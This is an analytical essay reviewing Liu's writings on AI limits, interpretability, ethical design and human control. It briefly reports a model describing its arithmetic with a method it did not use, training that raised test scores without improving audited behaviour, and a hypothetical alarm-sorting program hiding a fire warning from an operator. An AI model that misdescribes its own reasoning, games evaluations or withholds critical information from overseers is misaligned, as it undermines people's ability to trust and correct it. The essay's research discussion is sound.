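In the 2016 essay "On Some Important Issues about Artificial Intelligence", Liu hoped that strong AI would arrive soon and be efficient, safe, reliable and pleasant to use. He expected it to be an "organic compound" of science, the arts, philosophy and religion. It would mine big data but also detect the small, critical signs that come before a large change, such as one odd vibration in a turbine. He thought research on such systems could help people direct responses to wars, natural disasters and financial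 crises, repair complex industrial systems quickly, and build humanoid robots for difficult surroundings.

He wanted people, machines and the environment to share the work, as he did in his later books. He also complained that earlier models of such systems had not been tested experimentally for usability. Much of his own later work also lacks such tests.

The author note describes him as a professor in BUPT's School of Automation and director of the laboratory, so he held both posts at least six years before the 2022 byline. The note uses 教授, the ordinary Chinese word for a professor, so the "professor" in his English book may have been his actual title after all. It also lists four earlier works, on interface design, cognition in human–computer interaction and computer simulation.

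### The uncrossable boundary

By December 2022, Liu sounded much less hopeful. He wrote in *Science and Technology Daily* that a great gap remained between AI and human intelligence after more than twenty years of rapid development. He said the root cause was an "uncrossable boundary": AI is logical, and human intelligence is not necessarily so. In his view, AI researchers are trying to solve illogical problems by logical means.

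The argument has two weak points. Liu ties the gap to "the existing mathematical system" and to present designs of hardware and software, but people can change all of these, so the gap might not be permanent. He also assumes that a machine built from logical steps must behave logically, but a chatbot that does exact arithmetic at every step can still contradict itself within a paragraph.

Liu then accuses AI research of two "fatal shortcomings", which he names without explaining. The first is to "equate mathematics with logic". This criticism applies better to the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, when many researchers wrote knowledge down as logical rules, than to machine learning, which relies mostly on statistics and calculus. The second is to "confuse symbols with objects". Philosophers call a version of this the symbol grounding problem. For example, a program can use the word "fire" correctly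 without ever having detected a fire. Cameras and other sensors connect some words to things, but people still disagree about whether that amounts to understanding.

One passage in the article nearly repeats a sentence from the 2016 abstract. In both, Liu writes that a changeable system of people, machines and surroundings depends on keeping in step with many possibilities rather than on certainty. In 2016 he equated this with finding a quick way out of any difficulty. In 2022 he called it the ability to adapt to changes and added, "This is exactly what AI lacks." The article appeared on 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could attempt almost any task a user typed in.

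### The 2024 commentary

Less than a year and a half later, Liu was forecasting AI that adapts. The CGTN original has not turned up, but in the Lao News Agency's copy Liu writes that AI systems will become "more universal and adaptable". He expects progress in three kinds of learning:

- **Autonomous learning**, in which a system finds patterns in data that nobody has labelled. A label is a note such as "cat" that a person attaches to a photograph.
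- **Transfer learning**, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn a related one faster, as a driver of cars might learn to drive a lorry.
- **Multimodal learning**, in which a system learns from images, language and sound together.

These were safe predictions, because developers already used all three. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on unlabelled text in 2020, and GPT-4 could accept images as well as text in 2023. Liu was bolder about his own field. He thought that systems joining people, machines and environment might become an important breakthrough, with uses in smart cities, homes and transport, though they would first have to overcome privacy and security problems.

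He made four proposals for China and the rest of Asia, three of which would suit almost any new technology. The first was to train more people through new university courses, internships and support for research. Another was to bring companies, universities and government closer together, with public money for joint projects. He also suggested international cooperation through shared data, common technical standards and agreements between governments.

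In his proposal on regulation, Liu wanted laws to settle where people may use AI, what ethical standards apply and who is responsible when something goes wrong. He also wanted stronger protection of personal data, and systems transparent enough for users and regulators to understand how they reach decisions. China had already begun to legislate on some of these issues. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, required providers to take effective measures to make their services more transparent.

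The commentary is far more favourable to AI than the 2022 article. Liu does not mention the uncrossable boundary, and writes that AI has shown the potential to break through "traditional capability bottlenecks" in scientific research. He mentions only the familiar dangers of false information, lost jobs and breaches of privacy. He may have changed his mind after ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which he says "shocked the world". Or he may have been more positive because he was writing for a state broadcaster about an international forum. His 2026 essay supports the second explanation, because in it he again complains that AI has dealt only with calculation.

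### Three hurdles

In the 2023 book, published between the two press pieces, Liu names interpretability, learning and common sense as three hurdles that AI can't overcome. Research since then has made progress on all three, to different degrees.

Interpretability is the extent to which people can find out why a system gave the answer it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it arrived at Austin. When it added 36 and 59, it computed the approximate size of the answer and, separately, its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Researchers can therefore see some of what a model does, but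 can't rely on the model's own explanation. The tracing method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In his proposal on regulation, Liu asks only for "a certain degree" of transparency. If nobody could ever interpret a deep-learning system, a law that required understandable decisions would effectively ban deep learning. Liu's proposal is more practical, but it leaves regulators to decide how much transparency is enough.

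If Liu calls learning a hurdle because AI struggles to apply what it learns to new problems, the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with its unfamiliar code, is strong evidence against him. His claim is better supported if he means that AI needs more experience than people do to learn. A child hears roughly 100 million words by age thirteen, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or 150,000 times as many.

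Programs had passed one well-known test of common sense before the book came out. For this test, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed asking what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019 the best programs answered more than 90% of such questions correctly, but the test is narrow because it uses only short sentences of one type. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and gave Anthropic's employees a discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. Newer models did better in a second round later that year, so this looks more like a weakness that developers are reducing than a permanent limit.

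### Designing ethics into machines

In 2022, Liu also doubted that engineers could build ethics into a machine. Liu wrote that ethics is a complex pattern of behaviour for people to follow and even harder for machines to understand, so "ethical design" may be "more like science fiction than science".

Liu is persuasive if designing ethics means writing a complete list of rules. A rule against lying, for example, needs exceptions for surprise parties and for hiding refugees from a murderer, and those exceptions need their own exceptions. In the 2026 essay, Liu uses people's tolerance of white lies as an example of reasoning that classical logic handles badly. But developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by training it on examples and explanations, and whether that works has to be tested by experiment.

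In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that some of this training carries over to very different situations. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. They then tested it on fictional dilemmas that it faced itself, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not.

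The models trained on advice and stories applied what they had learned to situations unlike the training, which is evidence against Liu's view. This resembles the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of childhood, which Liu cites with approval in the 2026 essay, that children come to understand abstract concepts through what adults tell them. The failure of direct training supports Liu's caution, since a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model better behaved than it was.

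Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the result of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods generalize but did not show that the usual ones do. Ethical design is thus already a working branch of engineering, but nobody should trust its products without checking them. Liu was right that the problem is hard, but "science fiction" was too strong a description.

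His doubt fits poorly with the end of the same article, where he praises China for leading on the ethics of AI. In November 2022, China had submitted a position paper on the subject to a Geneva meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Liu presents the paper as one of China's "concrete actions" but doesn't discuss what it proposes. He also quotes researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, who said that China's approach to governing AI shouldn't be ignored. They meant that it would influence regulation around the world, not that they approved of it.

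Liu could reconcile the two positions by distinguishing ethical design, which builds ethics into the machine, from ethical governance, which assigns duties to the people who make and use it. Nearly all of his 2024 proposals concern governance. In them, he asks AI practitioners to follow ethical standards and take social responsibility, and asks that the law specify who is accountable for what.

### Loss of control and extinction

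Some AI researchers fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, and that this could even lead to human extinction. Liu doesn't discuss either possibility in the 2022 article, the 2024 commentary or the 2026 essay. He comes closest in the CGTN piece, where he calls for risk management to "prevent potential security threats" and keep AI systems running stably. Those threats could include anything from a hacked database to an AI system beyond human control, but the other dangers he names in the piece are much closer to hacking.

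Liu's silence on catastrophic risk is weak evidence of what he thinks, since none of the three pieces is mainly about it. The uncrossable boundary he describes doesn't imply that he considers such fears unrealistic, because a machine doesn't have to match people in every respect to escape their control. If Liu is right that machines can calculate but can't understand ethics, that limitation would make a powerful machine more dangerous.

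In the 2022 article, Liu discusses who should be in charge, people or machines. He says that people now set the main direction and machines handle the details. He expects machines to set some of the direction later, in "non-critical" matters, while people do some of the exacting work.

It is hard to know in advance which matters are critical. Suppose a power station lets a program choose which alarms to show the operator, who would otherwise face hundreds an hour. The program might hide the one that warns of a fire, even though sorting alarms seems a minor job. The operator would still formally be in charge, but couldn't overrule the program's decision without knowing about it.
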